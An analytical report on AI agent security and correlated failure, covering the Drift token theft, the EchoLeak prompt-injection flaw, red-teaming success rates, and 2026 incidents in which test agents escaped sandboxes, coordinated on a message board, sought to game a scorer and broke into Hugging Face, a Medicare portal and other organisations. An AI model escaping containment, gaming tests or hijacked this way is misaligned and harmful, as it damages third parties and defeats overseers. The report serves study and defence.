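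The logs did contain clues, because the attacker's traffic came from network addresses that were not on the list Salesloft published for genuine Drift traffic. Some of it came through Tor, a network that hides where users are. A service that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's addresses would have blocked the attacker's traffic. Cloudflare later recommended such restrictions.

The attackers relied entirely on stolen tokens. None of these accounts describes anyone deceiving the chatbot, and the theft would have gone the same way if Drift had answered visitors from a fixed script. The case is therefore poor evidence about the judgement of AI models. It illustrates how a supplier that connects one product to hundreds of companies accumulates hundreds of credentials in one place, and an AI agent needs such credentials to be useful. The failure was correlated, since one intrusion exposed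 many organisations within days. It was not systemic, because the attackers stole data and the victims, as far as anyone has reported, kept operating.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's emails and documents. The security firm Aim Labs found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, according to *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025). Microsoft had rolled out a fix by the time the flaw became public in June.

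An attacker could exploit a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot by sending one email, without the victim clicking on anything. When Copilot processed the email, instructions inside it could make the assistant collect private data and send it to the attacker. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) describes how the attack chained several bypasses to get past Microsoft's defences, including one for the filter that looks for injected instructions and one for the step that removes suspicious links. Both defences had some value, but the attacker needed to get past each only once to steal data.

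Willison calls the general pattern a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. An attacker can steal data this way only if the agent has all three. An assistant that reads strangers' emails and private files but cannot contact the outside world can't send the files to an attacker, though it may still give its user bad answers.

Nobody has publicly reported finding an attack that used EchoLeak. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence of malicious use when the flaw became public, and Microsoft said attackers had not accessed user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. In the official vulnerability record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an assessment by the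 US cyber security agency CISA dated 14 June 2025 lists exploitation as "none". Outsiders have little means of checking because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. Running it there also let Microsoft fix the flaw for every customer without their having to do anything.

EchoLeak fits the pattern in the incident catalogue described earlier, where researchers often demonstrate prompt injections but few victims are publicly known. This may be because attackers had easier options, such as using stolen tokens, or because some victims didn't notice the attacks.

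### How often hijacking succeeds in tests

In January 2025, CAISI published the results of an early experiment on how much an attacker gains by adapting to a particular model. The experiment used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from researchers at ETH Zurich in which an agent encounters planted instructions while doing a legitimate task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the best models at resisting such attacks.

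AgentDojo's strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Staff from CAISI and the UK government's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model using some of the tasks in the simulated office, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging environments, which they were not designed for.

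CAISI also found that attacks were more likely to succeed when repeated. Attempts to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks, ranging from sending an untrusted recipient a harmless email to stealing files for ransom, succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, an average of 80 per cent succeeded at least once. If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so the agent must have resisted some of the attacks consistently.

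These numbers are out of date because developers have trained newer models against the old attacks. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on AgentDojo in October 2026. Its fixed attacks succeeded on the first attempt in 0.8 per cent of cases against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.7 per cent against Claude Opus 5. Success rates rose when the attacker aimed for a wrong result close to the one the user wanted. These attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 13.7 per cent of cases on one attempt and 32.4 per cent within three, and against Claude Opus 5 in 3.4 and 7.5 per cent. An organisation might notice a payment to a stranger sooner than a payment to the right supplier for the wrong amount, so these subtler attacks deserve as much attention as obvious hijackings.

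*BrowseSafe++* (2026), also from October, is the closest recent match to CAISI's comparison of old and adapted attacks. It covers web-browsing agents on seven models and 1,024 tasks. The testers first tried a fixed injection on each task, then revised it in response to the agent, for up to 64 attempts in all.

| Test | Model | Success of existing attack | Success after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
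| CAISI, January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 81% |
| *BrowseSafe++*, October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% |
| *BrowseSafe++*, October 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% |
| *BrowseSafe++*, October 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| *BrowseSafe++*, October 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% |

The rows for the two years measure slightly different things. CAISI's team prepared its attacks in advance and tried them on unseen tasks, while the 2026 attacker could keep revising its attacks on the task being tested. Sonnet 5's lower figure under those harsher conditions probably reflects real progress. GPT-5.5 would have looked safer than Sonnet 5 if only the fixed attacks had been used, but Sonnet 5 looked safer once the attacker could adapt.

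In these tests, adapted attacks also succeeded more often when they only had to change the agent's answer than when they had to change something in an application, such as a setting or a record. The success rates were 40.6 and 7.9 per cent against Sonnet 5, and 81.4 and 28.5 per cent against GPT-5.5. However, the person reading a changed answer still has a chance to catch the error.

Different models also fail on many of the same tasks. The adapted attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 on about 314 tasks, and on 284 of these they also succeeded against the other six models, even though the testers tailored the attacks to each model separately. A firm that replaced one of the weaker models with another would have gained little protection on those tasks.

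Success rates are lower for human attackers because the usual measure counts every failed attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final message to the user gave no sign of it. In one scenario, attackers had to get the agent to mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

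Someone who could make 200 independent attempts, each with a half a per cent chance of success, would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In the competition, successes kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate, so the participants did not run out of ideas. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks which beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, while the reverse was not true. An attacker can therefore develop a method against a robust model and reuse it on weaker ones.

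The competition also made attacks easier in some ways than they are in practice. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would first have to find out which tools the agent has and what it is working on. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for single-message attacks of this kind, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

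### What AI does to the attacker's costs

A program can easily revise an attack 64 times, which would be tedious for a person. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues used a group of cooperating AI agents to do this. The agents still found attacks that worked, even though attacks carried over from the human competition now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. That low rate therefore doesn't show that developers have nearly solved the problem. The report comes from Google DeepMind, which has an interest in how robust its own Gemini models appear.

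Kurakin and colleagues found that every target became markedly less resistant when they used a more capable model as the attacker. Better models may therefore help attackers as well as defenders, and an unchanged model that passes its tests this year could fail them next year. They also found very low resistance in three leading models that anyone can download, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash. Their test made it easier for attacks to succeed, because the attacker only had to trigger a random, mostly harmless action, which a model has less reason to refuse, and because the researchers switched off the extra protections that Google places around Gemini.

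Attackers can also use AI to carry out much of a conventional break-in. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The operators got the model to cooperate by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. The model sometimes overstated its findings and claimed credentials that did not work, so people still had to check the results. Outsiders cannot verify the estimate, which comes from the company whose product the group misused.

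If the estimate is roughly right, AI mainly saves skilled attackers' time. A team that could once attack one network might attempt several at once, and targets that were not worth a week of a specialist's time become worth trying. The campaign does not show that AI let the group do anything skilled people could not have done.

The UK AI Security Institute measures how well AI models can attack computer networks by testing them on cyber ranges, which are mock networks for practising attacks. One range simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. In results from March 2026, GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed fewer than two steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed nearly ten with the same amount of computing. Models completed more steps when given more computing, which requires money but no expertise. In April, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all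 32 steps in three of its ten attempts.

These ranges have no active defenders to notice an odd login, cancel a token or disconnect a machine, and an attacking agent faces no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore does not claim that a model that completes the range could take over a well-defended company. Real networks also have quirks that have built up over years, which would hinder an attacker in some cases and help in others.

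How much the range's lack of defenders matters depends on the target. A bank whose staff watch its network all night is much harder to attack than the range. But the Drift intruder first got into Salesloft's systems in March 2025 and was still using Salesloft customers' tokens in August. Cloudflare, which sells security services, learned of the theft from its suppliers.

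## When one organisation's accident becomes an intrusion into another

In 2026 several AI companies found that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Each case was an internal accident for the company, because nobody there had asked for the intrusion, but it was also an external attack on the victim. This causes practical problems because the victim suffers the damage but the operator has the records that explain the intrusion, and neither may know that the other exists.

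### Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that many organisations download and build on. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a program with a specified vulnerability and had to exploit it to retrieve secret text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and others on a highly persistent research model that it never intended to release.

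Many of the tasks were probably impossible, since a vulnerability does not always give an attacker a way in. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. On 8 July one of them improvised a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests used the board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

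The test environment had no direct internet access, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software.

Between 11 and 13 July, they used Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online, together with weaknesses in the company's systems, to run commands on 41 of its servers. They downloaded four private code repositories, read private datasets and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging. They went from access to one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. According to an update to the first disclosure by OpenAI (2026), they also used four accounts on four other services, including one to relay traffic and another to store data.

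The breach could have spread to the many organisations that rely on Hugging Face. One agent put a draft change into a private repository of the company's source code, but the change never reached a release. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and verified that its published software was clean. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's later technical account, thought the agent had behaved somewhat cautiously and "wasn't trying to break things". An attacker intent on damage would have had much of the same access.

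Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, using an AI system that sorts security alerts. The company did not know who was responsible, so it reported the matter to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens. When its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, on their own machines.

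Hugging Face published its account of the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. An alert first led OpenAI to its own agents on 19 July, but the alert concerned their activity inside OpenAI's network and had no apparent link to Hugging Face. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

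Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several earlier warning signs or failed to act on them. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were passing messages, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had crashed the software service, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents regained internet access the next day.

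The investigators disagree about what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were after the answers to the test. Hugging Face gives the same explanation in its technical summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. METR's investigators think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the flags, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

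METR's reading is better supported in one respect, because its investigators saw the agents' messages and reasoning, whereas Hugging Face could observe only what happened on its own machines. But the investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the transcripts. Which reading is correct affects the remedy. Keeping answer keys off the internet would deter an agent looking for answers, but not one trying to fool the scorer. Removing impossible tasks should help in both cases, and so should changing the training, because OpenAI's review found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round a task's limits, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

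### The Medicare statistics portal

The ExploitGym agents had instructions to hack something, but another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while researching public spending on medicine. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from government emails and text messages that a minister released on 23 November. The agent got in between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, eastern Australian time. It was still 18 June in the United States, the date given in Information Age's September article, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs, and notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

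OpenAI told the agency that its model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The agent read parts of the site's program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, taken credentials or deleted anything. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", which seems fair for an old system that held no personal data. He also described the agent's contact with three other government sites as "entirely normal". That seems generous for one of them, since documents released in November show that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare before it turned to Medicare.

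OpenAI sent the notification at 2.42 am to a mailbox for public tip-offs. Staff found it the following afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts".

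That period lasted at least 29 days. It followed up to 54 days in which neither OpenAI nor the government had noticed anything, and sending the email faster would not have shortened that earlier period. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese acknowledged the government's part in this and said the investigation would examine why its systems had failed to detect the breach. Anyone else who found the same flaw in the meantime could presumably have used it.

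OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", while an Australian task force considered whether the intrusion was a crime. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that the government has since accepted every recommendation of its rapid review, including one requiring AI companies to report such incidents immediately.

### Anthropic's four incidents

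Two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which (about one in 23,500) had led to break-ins at three organisations. In every case, Claude's task was to find a flag on a fictional network. The instructions said there was no internet access, but there was.

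In the first case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated company, found the real one and broke into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages. The agent had not known the company existed, but it used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one organisation's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

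Anthropic's search missed some transcripts. While collecting records for METR in August, it found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty setup, arguing that Claude had reasonably taken real systems for part of the exercise. It withdrew much of that explanation in a later assessment. Its researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. Opus 4.7 also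 deleted records, which the July account did not mention.

In July, the company was optimistic partly because the research model had stopped its attack on its own. When researchers reran that part of the test, the model usually continued.

### One evaluator, several laboratories

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities before release, built the environments in all of Anthropic's incidents. This is certain for the first three, because Anthropic's July report names the company. According to the later assessment, the same partner built the fourth.

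According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. An Irregular spokesperson said the Meta incident arose from the same test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed, the news site ComplexDiscovery reported. The OpenAI incident was separate from the Hugging Face breach, which began on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

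Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the evaluator's account. Its engineers invented a company name for one test and checked it, but missed a little-known real domain with the same name. Because internet access was on, models from several customers targeted the real domain in a handful of runs. Irregular says that the public disclosures all refer to the same underlying issue and that it came from a single test scenario. That explanation fits the first incident in Anthropic's July report but not the other two, since Anthropic says that each of the three involved a different scenario.

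The incidents seem to have had two shared faults. The open internet connection played a part in all of Anthropic's incidents, across several scenarios, and the badly chosen name affected several laboratories within one scenario. Either fault is enough to call this a common-cause failure. The laboratories compete and train their models separately, yet their agents broke into outside systems because they had all relied on the same supplier's tests. Swapping one laboratory's model for another's would not have protected the real company, whose security was so weak that, in Irregular's view, most leading models could break in easily.

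It was also a mild example. The failures were spread over months and, according to Irregular, occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Because the name was shared, each additional laboratory using the test could cause another attack on the same domain, but did not add a new victim. The malicious package could have spread more widely, because its reach depended on how many strangers installed it before PyPI's security systems removed it.

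Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A shared fault in the test environment can explain how Irregular's customers' agents got online, but it doesn't explain why they attacked what they found there. Agents can also take unauthorised actions when they are given internet access on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 such access in one of its own tests, again with the model's cyber safeguards off. On 4 August it reported that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

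### How long the victims waited

The dates in the table come from the companies' own reports and the Australian documents.

| Victim | Agent broke in | Operator found out | Operator told the victim | Had the victim noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | Yes, by 16 July |
| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | No |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though one was still out of reach on 30 July | No, in the two cases where Anthropic got a reply |
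| Third parties in Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | After discovery, date not published | Not published |

Once the operators knew about the intrusions, they took between a few hours and a month to tell the victims. Most of the delay came before that, when the operators had the transcripts but had not searched them for intrusions. Irregular explains that this is hard in a hacking test because nearly every log contains suspicious commands, and the one that matters may come hundreds of steps into a run. The Medicare agent was doing ordinary research, so its commands should have stood out more.

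Hugging Face had cancelled some of its stolen credentials before OpenAI called, but the security company in the PyPI case had no reason to cancel anything until Anthropic contacted it.

Most of these cases were discovered because of the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic started its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in a review it began after the breach. OpenAI's alert of 19 July might have led it to the same discoveries without Hugging Face's announcement, but that is far from certain. The laboratories could also search months of detailed transcripts. A company that uses agents for purchasing or customer service may keep far fewer records, so a similar intrusion by one of its agents could easily go undetected.

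### Would a commercial agent do the same?

These agents ran without the safeguards that the laboratories put on commercial products, so the incidents may be weak evidence of how customers' agents behave. The companies' own tests support this. In preliminary experiments with ExploitGym, OpenAI found that the software and standing instructions from its products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Its coding agent, Codex, also has a mode in which a second model reviews risky actions before the agent takes them. This reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face runs that OpenAI tested.

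Anthropic reports that the cyber filters on its commercial model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it has studied in depth. The automatic reviewer in its coding product would have blocked two. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. All these results come from companies testing their own products after the event, when they knew what to look for.

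ExploitGym is also a fairly easy case for a filter that detects hacking, because the request is to hack something. The Medicare agent was asked for statistics, so there was nothing in the request for a filter to block, and only a check on the agent's later actions could have stopped it. OpenAI's published tests of its safeguards cover the ExploitGym runs, so they do not show how well such a check would have worked on the Medicare agent.

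Agents in ordinary use have done similar things on a small scale. For example, the OpenClaw agent cancelled a stranger's gym reservation, which was an accident for the agent's owner and an unauthorised change for the gym.

Newer models appear to behave better. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30 per cent figure may overstate how often they would attack a real system. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack.

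The 2026 cases are poor evidence of how often a customer's agent will break into another firm. They are better evidence about the laboratories, which run their most capable models with safeguards off and had connections to the outside world they did not know about or could not control. They also show what such models can do for someone who removes the safeguards on purpose. OpenAI expects attackers to adopt groups of cooperating agents like the group that entered Hugging Face, and to use them more skilfully.

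## Why many organisations could fail at the same time

Several AI laboratories had similar accidents in 2026 partly because they used the same outside evaluator. Organisations that deploy agents share many more suppliers. This makes them more likely to fail at the same time, even if it doesn't make any one of them more likely to fail.

### The same average, a different worst year

Suppose that 1,000 organisations each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious agent failure in any year. If the failures are independent, an average of ten organisations fail each year. The standard deviation, which measures how much the number varies between years, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. Most years have between seven and thirteen failures, and fewer than one year in 500 has more than twenty.

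Now suppose that all 1,000 depend on one component, which has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year and whose failure stops them all. The average is still ten failures a year, but all 1,000 organisations fail together in about one year in 100 and none fail in the other years. Real organisations lie somewhere between these extremes, but even weak dependence makes the number of failures vary much more from year to year. If the correlation between any two organisations' failures is 0.01, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always fail together, the standard deviation rises from about 3 to about 10.

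Simultaneous failures can do more harm than separate ones, even when the average number of failures is the same. In an ordinary year, a firm that loses its booking system can hire a consultant or pass customers to a competitor. When all 1,000 firms fail at once, the consultants are busy and the competitors' systems are down too.

Nagaraj and Lee prove a general result of this kind for large numbers of agents. In their model, each agent's loss has two parts. One part is independent of what happens to other agents and has mean *m*. The other comes from a common shock, which happens with probability *p* and costs *M* per agent on average. They measure risk by expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst (1 − *t*) of cases, where *t* is a level the analyst chooses. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall per agent tends to

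*Mp*/(1 − *t*) + *m*

provided *p* is at most 1 − *t*.

For example, if *M* = 100, *p* = 0.01, *m* = 1 and *t* = 0.95, the measure covers the worst 5 per cent of years. In a typical century, the worst five years include one shock year, with a loss of 101 per agent, and four ordinary years, with losses of about 1 each. The average loss over those five years is 105 ÷ 5, or 21, compared with an expected loss of 2 over all years. The condition on *p* ensures that the shock years all fit within the worst 5 per cent.

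Adding agents averages out independent losses but not losses from a common shock. With 10,000 agents instead of 100, the random variation in the average loss shrinks by a factor of ten, so the average loss in an ordinary year is very close to 1 per agent. In a shock year, each agent still loses an extra 100, however many agents there are. Without a common shock, the average loss in the worst years would fall towards 1 as the number of agents grew.

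Dividing the agents between two suppliers also has limited benefit. If each supplier has an independent 1 per cent chance of failure, each shock causes half as much loss per agent on average, but shocks come about twice as often, so the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of years stays at 21. The benefit appears only in rarer disasters, with the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of years falling by about half, from 101.

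The theorem assumes that a common shock exists. Evidence for that assumption has to come from what agents share and from what happened when similar things failed.

### Four shared dependencies

An agent needs a model, a company to run the model, software that turns the model's output into actions, and an identity that other systems accept. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides the software into two parts. The harness runs the agent's loop and may include the approval steps, while the scaffold connects the model to tools and memory. Many organisations use the same ready-made versions, such as Claude Code, Codex or OpenClaw, and the same connectors to products like Salesforce. An identity provider is a service that checks who a user or agent is and issues the tokens that other systems accept.

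Each of these can fail by stopping or by continuing to work while agents do the wrong thing. The cases in the table are hypothetical except the Drift theft.

| Shared dependency | Loss of service | Wrong or hijacked action |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier withdraws the model, and every agent that needs it stops. | An update misreads a common type of invoice, or an attacker finds wording that hijacks the model in many settings. |
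| Cloud or model provider | A data centre fails and takes several suppliers' models offline. | An intruder alters the model's replies before they reach customers' agents. |
| Agent software and connectors | A faulty release crashes every agent that installs it. | A release skips an approval step, or a thief takes the tokens that a connector's maker holds, as at Drift. |
| Identity provider | Agents can't renew their tokens, so other systems refuse them. | An intruder issues valid tokens in the names of customers' agents. |

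Staff usually notice a loss of service quickly, because the work stops. The damage then depends mainly on how long the organisation can manage without its agents. But wrong actions can continue for weeks while every monitor shows the system working normally, and fixing the cause does not reverse false payments or recover leaked files. A loss of service can also lead to wrong actions. For example, an agent that stops halfway through an order may have paid the supplier without recording the payment, so its replacement pays again.

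Organisations may not know that they share a dependency. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain in which large cloud companies sell ready-made AI to other firms, which adapt it and sell it on, sometimes through several intermediaries. Knowledge of the risks tends to stay inside each company. Two hospitals could deliberately buy scheduling agents from rival vendors and discover during an outage that both products run on the same model.

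### Do different models fail alike?

If models from different companies made unrelated mistakes, most errors in a market with many models would affect only one model's customers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' mistakes are related in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard.

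They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They left out questions that either model got right, because two accurate models agree most of the time just by being right. On Helm, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

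Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more than others did, and so did more accurate models. Kim and colleagues' regression implies that two Helm models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer about 74 per cent of the time. Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99.8 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although no public information links them.

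The comparison with random guessing exaggerates the problem somewhat. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so well-informed people would also choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. And if the answer key contains an error, models that answer correctly are counted as sharing a mistake. Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' answers were much more alike. But those tasks have no wrong answers, so the result doesn't show whether models share more mistakes than people do.

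Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, the share would have been about 0.3 per cent. Some of the difference is legitimate, because accurate models should agree on which applicants are unsuitable. Still, the simulation illustrates how separate decisions can have almost the same effect as a single decision when the models rank applicants similarly.

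It is less clear why models from competing companies resemble one another. They learn from much of the same public text, and according to AI Central's newsletter commentary *Investor and Informant*, several leading Chinese laboratories also trained their models heavily on Claude's outputs between 2023 and 2025. If so, one company's quirks could appear in models that seem unrelated to it. Whatever the reason, shared errors on exam questions are only indirect evidence about agents, because an agent can check its work and can also act on a small misreading, for example by making a mistaken payment.

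In *BrowseSafe++*, the October 2026 test of web-browsing agents, all six other models also failed on about 90 per cent of the tasks where tailored attacks beat Claude Sonnet 5. If the models' weaknesses were unrelated, even three of those six (GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) would have failed together on only about 48 per cent of the tasks. Some tasks are probably easier to attack whatever the model, which would explain part of the overlap. Firms whose agents all do those tasks would be exposed together even if each firm used a different model.

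### Reusing one attack

An attacker who wants to hit many organisations with little effort would prefer to write one text and use it against all of them. Attacks that worked on robust models in the human hacking competition often worked on weaker ones too, but later tests by Kurakin and colleagues suggest that such attacks become less effective over time.

If the success rates of the fixed attacks in *BrowseSafe++* held outside the laboratory, someone who exposed the agents of 1,000 organisations to one such attack would hijack the agents of roughly 5 to 29 organisations. That would be a serious crime, but not a common-cause failure of the whole group.

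An attack on many organisations seems more likely to succeed if most of them use the same model. Similar models may also share weaknesses, but when the targets use the same one, an attacker can buy access to it, revise the attack in private until it works, and then send it to all of them. In CAISI's early experiment, attacks developed in a simulated office also worked on the same model in simulated banking and travel settings. Real organisations give their agents different instructions, tools and permissions, so fewer attacks would carry over between them than between similar simulations. How many fewer is unknown, and this is probably the most important missing number in the argument that relying on one model creates systemic risk.

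### CrowdStrike and Amazon Web Services

Two recent outages show what happens when many organisations lose a common supplier. Neither depended on AI agents.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on its customers' computers, sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows machines. Neowin reported that CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million devices. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) puts this at less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines.

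Many people relied on the organisations whose machines were affected. According to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024), the insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage disrupted a quarter of the 500 largest US companies, including every airline in that group. It estimated their direct losses at $5.4 billion, an average of $43.6 million per affected company, and expected insurance to cover only $540 million to $1.08 billion. Parametrix's chief executive said that worldwide losses could reach $15 billion. These are quick estimates from a company that sells insurance against such events, but even a much smaller loss would be large for a mistake that lasted 78 minutes.

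Withdrawing the update didn't restart the computers that had already crashed. ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses* reported that more than 97 per cent of the Windows machines running CrowdStrike's software were back online by 24 July, five days after the update. Microsoft expected full recovery to take several weeks.

The outage disrupted only 21 per cent of the software and IT services companies in the Fortune 500, because most of that industry runs on Linux, a different operating system. If the others had gone down as well, their customers would have been affected too.

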